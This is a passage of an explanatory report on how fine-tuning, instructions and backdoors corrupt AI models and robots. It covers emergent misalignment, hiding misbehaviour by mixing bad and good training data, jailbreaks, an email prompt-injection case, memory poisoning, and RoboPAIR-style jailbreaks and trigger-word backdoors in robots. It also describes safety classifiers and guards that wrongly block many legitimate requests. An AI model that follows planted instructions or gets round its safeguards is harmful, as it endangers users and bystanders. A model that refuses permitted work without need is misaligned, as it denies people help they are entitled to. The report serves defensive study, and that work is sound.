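The score is the rise in bad behaviour after training, as a share of the largest rise possible. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it is 40 points out of a possible 80. The average score was 0.565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral 3 14B, and 0.001 for the least susceptible, Qwen3.8 27B. Model size made no clear difference. Qwen3.8 may have scored low because its unusual design left the fine-tuning method less to change, so it might not resist other methods. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its high score.

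Training on insecure code, the original dataset, produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in this test, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. A developer who asked only those eight questions would have missed the change. The models and training settings differed from Costa and Vicente's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The scoring is also uncertain. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored identical answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on odd but harmless material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and about 5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence of a malicious persona, but these effects could not easily account for rates of 40% or 60%.

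### When harmless data weakens safety

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) examines one possible cause. Training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can teach it to refuse less in general, so it also complies with harmful requests it never saw in training.

The researchers built a dataset of harmless examples that models tended to refuse. A safety classifier flagged none of the examples. They fine-tuned three small models and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to dangerous requests from 1 to 5. On one set of requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on the new dataset and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

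The effect was strong only when the model couldn't learn a narrow exception instead. In one comparison, the model initially refused two sets of harmless examples at nearly the same rate (94% and 91%). Training on the first set, which had a superficial pattern the model could learn to ignore, led to an attack success rate of 5%. Training on the second, which had no such pattern, led to a rate of 69%.

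An accident this severe is unlikely, because the researchers designed the examples to provoke refusals, and ordinary data did little harm. A milder version seems possible when a developer tries to train a model to stop refusing harmless questions, since that training also rewards answering where the model used to refuse.

In this explanation, the model learns to decline less, which doesn't require a bad character, whereas in emergent misalignment it does harmful things that nobody asked for. But the two can overlap. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that removing refusals in one area could also cause misalignment elsewhere (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*).

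### What attackers and defenders can expect

When narrow training also changes a model's wider behaviour, an attacker who wants one hidden flaw has more trouble keeping it hidden. Users might not notice for months that a coding model inserts vulnerabilities, but they will notice if it recommends poisoning a spouse. The attacker also can't easily control the wider changes. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall misalignment rate often differed widely in which behaviours had changed.

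An attacker can hide the wider misbehaviour by mixing the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. When 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the questions looked like coding tasks, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

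The result resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the subject or format of the bad examples, so nobody has to choose one. It could also happen by accident, since any bad examples that slip into a developer's data will normally be mixed with many good ones.

Defenders should therefore test a fine-tuned model on questions that resemble its training data as well as on standard ones. They can also examine the model's internal activity. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Anthropic has developed a similar method, called persona vectors, for tracking shifts in a model's character during training.

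Checking the data before training is harder. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of their false-fact datasets. Persona vectors detected that the data was false but did not identify which version would misalign the model more.

Developers can apply the result of the teaching control through inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested or acceptable. This often prevents misalignment on ordinary questions. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour can remain tied to the instruction, so that similar or even opposite wording brings it back.

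### Whether the model's values have changed

Emergent misalignment is arguably a change in a model's values, if values are steady tendencies to pursue some ends over others. The bad behaviour extends to subjects far from the training data, and knowing how to write insecure code doesn't explain why a model would call for enslaving humans.

The original insecure-code model misbehaved only some of the time. Even on the eight questions that brought out the most misalignment, it gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. "They're not coherent," Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine. A person who recommended murder one time in five, or only when a particular topic came up, would seem disturbed more than committed to a set of values. Most of these experiments also score only single answers, so they can't show whether a model would keep working towards a harmful end over a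 long task.

Gupta and colleagues warn against inferring intentions from outputs, because role-play or confusion can produce the same words as a real intention. Marks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by attributing values to the assistant character rather than to the network that produces it, much as a reader can discuss what a novel's character wants without attributing those wants to the author. On that view, bad training changes which character the model plays, and the helpful one may still be available. This fits the evidence better than saying the model has acquired new values, and it helps explain why a little good training can sometimes undo the change. Under either explanation, a user who asks for advice while the model is playing the wrong character may still get bad advice.

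## Corrupting behaviour through instructions

Someone who can't access a model's weights or training data can still change its behaviour by giving it instructions. The weights stay the same, so the change lasts only while the instructions remain in the model's context.

A chatbot receives the system prompt, the user's request and any web page or email as a single stream of text, so the model has to tell which passages are instructions and which are only material to work on. An ordinary email program doesn't have this problem, because it displays the text of a message without acting on it.

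Safety training also competes with training to be helpful. Zou and Hausenloy (2025) point out in *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* that a model that blocks too many requests is almost useless, so developers have to let it answer many borderline ones. An instruction that conflicts with a safety constraint may pass as borderline, or take a form that the safety examples never covered. Such instructions can come from users, operators, or third parties whose text the model reads.

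### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user deliberately words a request to get an answer that the AI's safety rules forbid. Early jailbreaks were easy, and people shared them widely online. Developers have since made jailbreaking much harder. On one collection of known jailbreaks, the original GPT-4 scored 37% for safety, while two OpenAI models available by early 2025 scored about 72%.

More than a quarter of the attempts still worked. In a public contest in late 2024, participants broke 23 of 25 models. The other two were prototypes from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest and that Zou co-founded.

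Most jailbreaks unlock one kind of answer and little else. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so it is more useful to someone whose plan has many steps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that one such jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to help with cyberattacks. Research by one of the two researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

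### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, because the instructions come from a third party's email, web page or file.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

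The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Newer models have since replaced both. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

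Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because the competitors could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker rarely has this information, but can put the same text in front of many agents. If the 0.5% rate held outside the competition, an injection that 10,000 agents read would succeed about 50 times.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and the success rate of attacks against it was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers therefore recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides its actions. An agent that summarises strangers' emails, for example, doesn't need permission to make payments.

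### Memory poisoning

Closing the session normally ends a prompt injection, but many agents now keep notes from one session to the next. The notes make them better at long tasks. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing a card game, the newer Claude Fable 5 improved three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

In memory poisoning, an agent copies a planted instruction into its notes and reads it again in later sessions, long after the user has closed the page it came from. By then the instruction may look like something the user asked for. Deleting the note removes the instruction, but somebody has to find it first, and switching to a new model won't help if the new model reads the same notes. The earlier experiment on a chatbot's memory planted only misinformation, but a false note in an agent's memory could also change what the agent does.

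Providers can check memory as they check other input. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safety checks on its Fable models cover memory, files, search results and connected services as well as the user's latest message. These checks mainly target dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks and biology, so a planted note that changed a supplier's bank details might not trigger them.

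### The change to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt applies to every user of a product, so one edit can change thousands of conversations at once. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case, in which a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

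xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the company's statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process and broken its internal policies. It reversed the edit and promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

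This account comes from xAI alone, and the company did not say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Two such changes in about three months suggest that people could ignore the review because no technical barrier enforced it, so the promised checks address the right problem.

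Publishing the prompts is a weaker remedy. Outsiders can spot a lasting change if the published text matches the one in use, but they would probably miss an edit that lasted a few hours. People noticed the Grok edit quickly because it affected answers about baseball. An edit that slanted answers only on one obscure subject could last much longer. Neither remedy restrains an operator whose managers want the harmful instruction in the prompt.

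### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that the company gave only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The underlying model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their findings reached the White House, partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

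The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. But it argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The review also found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

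Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but outside specialists largely agreed with it. The company had asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to examine Amazon's report. Kahn writes that she considered the behaviour essential to defenders, who need to ask a model to fix faulty code, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that opposed the controls and pointed out that other models could review code in a similar way.

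Others worried that the order itself could do harm. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that weaker defences at foreign banks would also endanger American ones. Alan Woodward called the restriction a "very blunt instrument" and feared that customers would turn to Chinese models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the bypass would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter wrongly flagged routine coding and debugging more often, which supports that prediction.

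### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding was an emergency. Even the meaning of "jailbreak" was disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by another method, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

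In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to find its level.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
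| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed one critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick fix.

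Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's bypass would probably also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The scale therefore measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, not how harmful the answer is. As other models improve, the same bypass will score lower even though it is no less useful to a criminal.

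Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangers, such as biological weapons. But they object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate them. The ban on lowering a calculated level doesn't solve this, because a developer can still give low scores at the start. They propose an independent body that would grade reports, alert every affected company and allow publication after a fix, as a US coordination centre has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

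### Safeguards around hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can check its inputs and outputs, mainly with classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that detect forbidden requests or answers and stop the main model from responding. A jailbreak then has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's own refusals.

According to Zou and Hausenloy, an early version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's automated tests. But in a public trial in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels after five days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The early prototype also refused many legitimate requests and needed about 20% more computing, though later versions reduced both problems.

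Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic doubts that any company can rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch the attacker first. Because some attacks become visible only across many requests, it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, which means business customers give up some privacy.

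Classifiers will usually block far more harmless requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block clearly criminal work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic deliberately has them block many requests that are probably harmless as well, which it calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then gets answers to these probably harmless requests first.

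To soften the effect, Fable 5 passes most blocked requests to a weaker model and tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw it on roughly 8% of its tasks. The rate varied widely between users. Someone planning a holiday might never notice the classifiers, but at launch they blocked almost every question about biology.

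In August a retrained classifier reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, so most of the original blocks seem to have been unnecessary. Professional work in fields such as virology and drug design remained blocked, because a request's wording often doesn't show whether the person wants to make a medicine or a weapon.

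Account checks address that problem by verifying who is asking. Anthropic gives vetted security and biology professionals access to models with fewer restrictions, since the same request can be part of a crime or a paid security test depending on who authorised it. This reduces wrongful refusals for people who can prove what they do. It helps students and independent researchers without institutional backing less, and anyone who steals a vetted account may also gain its permissions.

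Bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks before criminals use them. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign secrecy agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider far too broad. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no secrecy agreement but pays nothing.

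Many companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

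## Robots that are taught or told to cause harm

When a model controls a robot, breaking the model's safety constraints can directly injure someone. Roboticists studied this problem before language models controlled robots. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) programmed a robot to help people, then made it act against people by changing one line of code.

One experiment used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, in a simple game. One robot stood in for a person and the other was her assistant. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one winning and one losing, and only the assistant knew which was which. The "person" picked one and started walking towards it.

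About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It inferred the person's goal from her direction, assumed she would follow its pointing, and predicted where both of them would end up after each action. It then scored each outcome for the person (*p*) and for itself (*r*), giving each player a higher score the farther that player ended up from the losing button. The assistant chose the action with the highest overall score, *q*. The three versions differed only in how they defined *q*.

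| Version | Overall score | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *p* | Pointed to the winning button if the person headed for the losing one |
| Competitive | *q* = *r* | Went for the winning button itself, whatever the person wanted |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*p* | Pointed to the losing button if the person headed for the winning one, and otherwise did nothing |

The aggressive version is a working example of the flipped sign that Yampolskiy had imagined in a system for curing cancer. A robot needs to predict what will happen to a person in order to protect her, and it can use the same prediction to make her lose. In the experiment, a second robot programmed to follow the pointing stood in for the person, so the results don't show how easily the aggressive robot could mislead real people.

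Vanderelst and Winfield still supported building ethical robots, but they concluded that engineering alone can't prevent misuse and that laws would have to. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield wrote that the benefits far outweigh the risks. He suggested that a robot's ethical functions should work only after a secure server had authenticated them. In their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield considered a similar check feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers. That seems right, since someone who can rewrite the scoring line can probably remove the check too.

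### From a command to a movement

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote their robot's rules by hand, so one line of code could define its values. A trained model decides what many newer robots do, so they have no such line.

In one common design, a language model receives the user's request and a map or picture of the surroundings, then writes a plan using commands the robot supports, such as walking forward or taking a photo. Ordinary software turns each command into motor movements.

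*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model as having three parts. The first converts camera images into numbers, the second is a language model that combines these numbers with the instruction, and the third produces the robot's movements. Many of these models also take in the positions of the robot's joints.

Developers mostly train such models to imitate demonstrations, often recorded while a person operated the robot by remote control. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

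−Σ log P(*a* | *o*, *l*)

Here *a* is the demonstrator's action at a given moment, *o* is everything the robot has observed up to then, and *l* is the instruction. The total is lowest when the model gives a high probability to the demonstrator's actions. Nothing in the formula measures harm, so the model learns a dangerous movement as readily as a safe one. One widely used collection has about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, and a developer can't easily check them all.

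An attacker can interfere at several points. Someone who contributes demonstrations can poison the training data, and a supplier can tamper with the model's weights. A user can try a jailbreak, and a stranger can put misleading text or objects in front of the robot's camera. False laser or satellite signals can hide an obstacle or make the robot lose track of its position. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of over 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add that planted memories can make a robot repeat unsafe behaviour. They also warn that errors spread, so a robot that misidentifies an object will plan badly and then move badly.

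### The RoboPAIR tests

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks could make robots act dangerously. They chose three systems that gave an attacker different amounts of access. Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia, wrote driving plans for short video clips but didn't control a car. The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree, took spoken commands and appeared to use the older GPT-3.5.

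The RoboPAIR method adapted an existing automated attack on chatbots. One language model writes a request, and a second scores how harmful the robot's response is. A third checks whether the robot could carry it out, because a chatbot jailbreak often produces a story about an action or uses commands the robot doesn't have. The first model then uses the scores to improve its request.

The researchers gave each system seven harmful tasks and tried each one five times. The tasks included hitting a pedestrian, blocking an emergency exit and finding the most harmful place for a bomb. Direct requests succeeded in 5 of 35 attempts on Dolphins, 1 of 35 on the Jackal and 3 of 35 on the Go2. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on each system. The Go2 physically carried out the actions, and the researchers called this the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot. They told the manufacturers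 before publishing.

A much simpler approach worked almost as well. After a robot refused a harmful request, Robey and colleagues asked for the same action again with fewer details about its purpose. This succeeded in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 attempts on the three robots. They concluded that these robots were "fundamentally unaligned", since even a thinly disguised request got past their refusals. Their conclusion applies to these three systems, which were built on models that are now old.

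### What later tests add

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes models that refuse a command in words but still produce the instructions that make the robot carry it out. A test that checks only the model's written reply would count this as a refusal.

Anyone who can put up a sign could also try to hijack a robot without speaking to it. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research on prompt injection in the physical world, in which the robot's camera picks up misleading text in its surroundings and the model treats the text as an instruction.

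The Go2 was also used in a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the presenters got the robot dog to attack a person just by talking to it. A demonstration like this shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

Robots can also accept dangerous commands without a jailbreak. In a study of language models for controlling robots, every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm (reported in Lindahl, 2025). The researchers called for independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine.

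*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements. A simulated robot in a simulated home received 300 dangerous household instructions, disguised with five kinds of jailbreak. With GPT-4o as the planner and no extra safeguards, 47.7% of the attacks ended in the intended harm, such as a fire. RoboPAIR's rate was 49.7%, about half its 2024 rate.

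The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that robots have become safer. The test counted only harm that happened in the simulator, not dangerous plans that failed halfway. The same robot completed only 64.8% of its safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it lacked the skill to finish them. A more capable robot might refuse more often, but it would also be better at carrying out the attacks it didn't refuse.

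### Backdoors in robot control

A backdoor lets the attacker stay away while the robot is working, because someone else can unknowingly supply the trigger. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) planted a backdoor in four small open-weight models that translated a user's request into driving commands. They put it in a small file of additional weights that a robot's developer might download. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the robot was meant to turn left, whatever the user had asked.

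The backdoor worked in about 83% of attempts on average, both in simulation and on a small physical robot car. Without the trigger, the models carried out more than 93% of requests correctly. When the researchers corrupted only an intermediate description of the movement, the attack often failed because the model used the user's original request to write the final command. A planted behaviour therefore has to persist through every step between the model and the motors, so defenders have several places to catch it.

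A wrong turn by a toy-sized car is harmless, but the same kind of attack could do more damage with a different robot. In October, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported on a backdoor developed by researchers at Binghamton University. A single code word activates the backdoor, which could redirect a robot's task towards a human hand. The team also built a defence meant to detect unsafe plans before the robot acts, according to *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026).

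The trigger can also be something the robot sees. Li, Yin and colleagues describe attacks on vision-language-action models in which the trigger is a patch in the camera image, a patch combined with certain words, or an ordinary physical object. In one attack, the trigger is the position of the robot's joints when it starts a task, so a person watching would see nothing unusual in the room.

To save time, many of these models plan a short series of movements from one camera image and carry it out before processing another. Another attack exploits this with a backdoor that makes the arm drift off course during those movements. The drift starts and stops smoothly, so software that checks for sudden jerks doesn't detect it.

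Most of this research targets the open-weight model OpenVLA, and much of it uses simulated tabletop tasks. Success in simulation is weaker evidence that an attack would work in a real workplace than the robot-car result is, because lighting, camera angles and joint wear vary more in a real workplace. An attack that depends on an exact visual pattern may fail when those conditions change.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tested a defence in which a second language model compares the user's request with the command and blocks the command if they don't match. This cut the backdoor's success rate to about 20% and had little effect on normal requests, but it increased the response time from under one second to between eight and nine. A robot moving at walking pace (1.4 metres per second) would travel about 12 metres while it waited for its next command. The check also detects only mismatches between the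 request and the command, so it wouldn't stop a robot from obeying a harmful request.

### Why text filters miss physical danger

Chatbot filters look for dangerous content in words, but the words of a dangerous robot command may contain none. "Walk forward" is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous at the top of a staircase with a child in the way. The simple attack in the RoboPAIR tests worked because the request left out the harmful purpose and described only an ordinary movement.

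Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues in *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) that safety is absolute for chatbots, which should never give anyone a bomb recipe, but depends on context for robots. In his example, a robot pours boiling water, and the kettle tilts and the water flows the same way whether it lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

The contrast between robots and chatbots is overstated, because context matters for chatbots too, as Anthropic found with biology and security questions. But a chatbot's provider can check a customer's identity once, while a robot has to keep track of who is nearby, and that can change while its arm is moving.

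In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a text filter doesn't check whether a movement is physically safe for a particular robot in a particular room. They recommend testing each proposed action against physical constraints as well as checking its meaning.

Showing the filter a picture of the room made it miss more attacks in the household benchmark. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 44.4% of attacks when it read only the text of the robot's plan and 66.1% when it also received the camera image. The researchers suggest that the image made the request look harmless because it mostly showed ordinary household objects. A filter needs to work out which object or person makes the action dangerous, and these classifiers apparently could not do that reliably.

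### Guard models

A guard is a separate system, often an AI model, that checks what the robot is about to do. Some guards check the request, some check the finished plan, and others check each action just before the robot performs it. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for separate checks because safety training alone does not reliably stop a model's unsafe decision from becoming a physical action.

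The household benchmark tested six guards with GPT-4o as the planner. The table shows some of the results.

| Guard and what it checked | Attacks ending in harm | Safe requests blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec: each action, using fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision: the plan and a camera image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
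| Llama Guard 3 Vision: the plan only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard: the plan only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe: each action, with a language model's reasoning | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

Every guard reduced harm. RoboSafe prevented the most, but it also blocked about nine in ten safe requests, which made the robot nearly useless. Owners would probably switch the guard off.

These results also make an earlier test less convincing. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports that its guard stopped a real robot arm from swinging a knife and from throwing a block down from a height. Both tasks were dangerous, so a guard that blocked almost everything would have passed. A convincing test has to include safe tasks with the same objects, such as cutting bread with the knife.

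When Llama Guard checked only the request, before the robot made a plan, harm fell to 20.1% and the guard blocked just 2.7% of safe requests. Checking the plan instead gave roughly the same protection but caused far more false alarms. This suggests that better protection doesn't inevitably mean more false alarms, although Wang and colleagues think it does. However, checking only the request missed 67.2% of attacks that described the harmful action in innocent words, so an attacker who knew which guard a robot used would choose that kind of attack.

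RoboSafe's checks took an average of 22.8 seconds for each safe task, while AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time. Guards that inspect individual actions may step in only after the robot has carried out part of a dangerous plan. A check before the robot starts avoids this but can't respond to a person who walks into the room later.

The guards ranked in the same order when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the planner, so the findings don't depend on one model. But the whole benchmark ran in a simulator. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several other robot defences that researchers have tested only in simulation, and a few they have also tried on real machines.

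### Limits that do not depend on the AI

Barez wants a robot's final safeguards to work even when the AI is wrong. He proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. He argues that a robot shouldn't rely on a chatbot's reasoning to decide whether it can safely swing a heavy arm near someone's face.

Safety rules for robots have a long history in factories. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of attacks on robots, notes that factories usually keep people out of the area where fast, powerful robots work. Newer robots that share a workspace with people need other limits. Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, an international specification that sets out how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate from a robot.

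Such limits work because physical harm depends partly on quantities that simple equipment can measure. A moving arm has kinetic energy ½*mv*², where *m* is its effective mass and *v* its speed. At 1 metre per second, a 5-kilogram arm has 2.5 joules, and at half that speed it has only about 0.6. A controller that caps the speed doesn't have to interpret the command, so it gives the same protection whether the command came from an honest user, a jailbreak or a backdoor.

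However, the limit has to be one the model can't switch off, because otherwise it protects people only while the model behaves well. Robey and colleagues found in 2024 that a spoken command could make the Go2 turn off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into things.

Ordinary hacking can also defeat software limits. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid from within Bluetooth range, without a password. An intruder with that control could probably change any limit stored on the same computer. A separate safety controller, or a motor too weak to exceed the limit, would be much harder to bypass.

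Even perfect limits on force, speed and distance would leave many harms possible. The RoboPAIR tests included several tasks that required little force, such as secretly watching people, blocking an emergency exit and carrying a bomb to a chosen place. The household benchmark included fires, electric shocks and poisoning, which a robot can cause without touching anyone. A robot can also hurt someone by pouring boiling water slowly or dropping a heavy object from outside the protected zone.

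Some useful tasks also require actions that these limits would forbid. A robot that helps a patient get dressed has to enter the space around their body, and a kitchen robot has to handle knives. An emergency stop is not always safe, for example if the robot is holding someone up. Attackers may also want a robot to stop, and Li, Yin and colleagues list "freezing attacks" among the known threats.

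For these reasons, other researchers put more weight on judgement. Barez is also an author of *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which calls for several layers of safeguards that consider context. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the paper's proposals as clearer written rules for the model, checks at several stages, and training data that teaches robots about safety. George Pappas, the paper's senior author, says robots need "the judgment to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous".

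*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) tests one way to combine the two approaches. A model writes safety rules based on the robot's surroundings, and a separate filter enforces them. This can cover hazards that obstacle avoidance misses. But the filter depends on the model writing good rules, so it can't replace a fixed limit on how hard or fast the robot moves.

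Fixed limits are most useful against outsiders and users who can change what the AI does but not how the robot is built. They offer little protection against a manufacturer who leaves them out or an owner who has the tools to remove them. Vanderelst and Winfield looked to the law to deal with such people, although courts have not settled who would be liable for an injury.

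## What harm has followed

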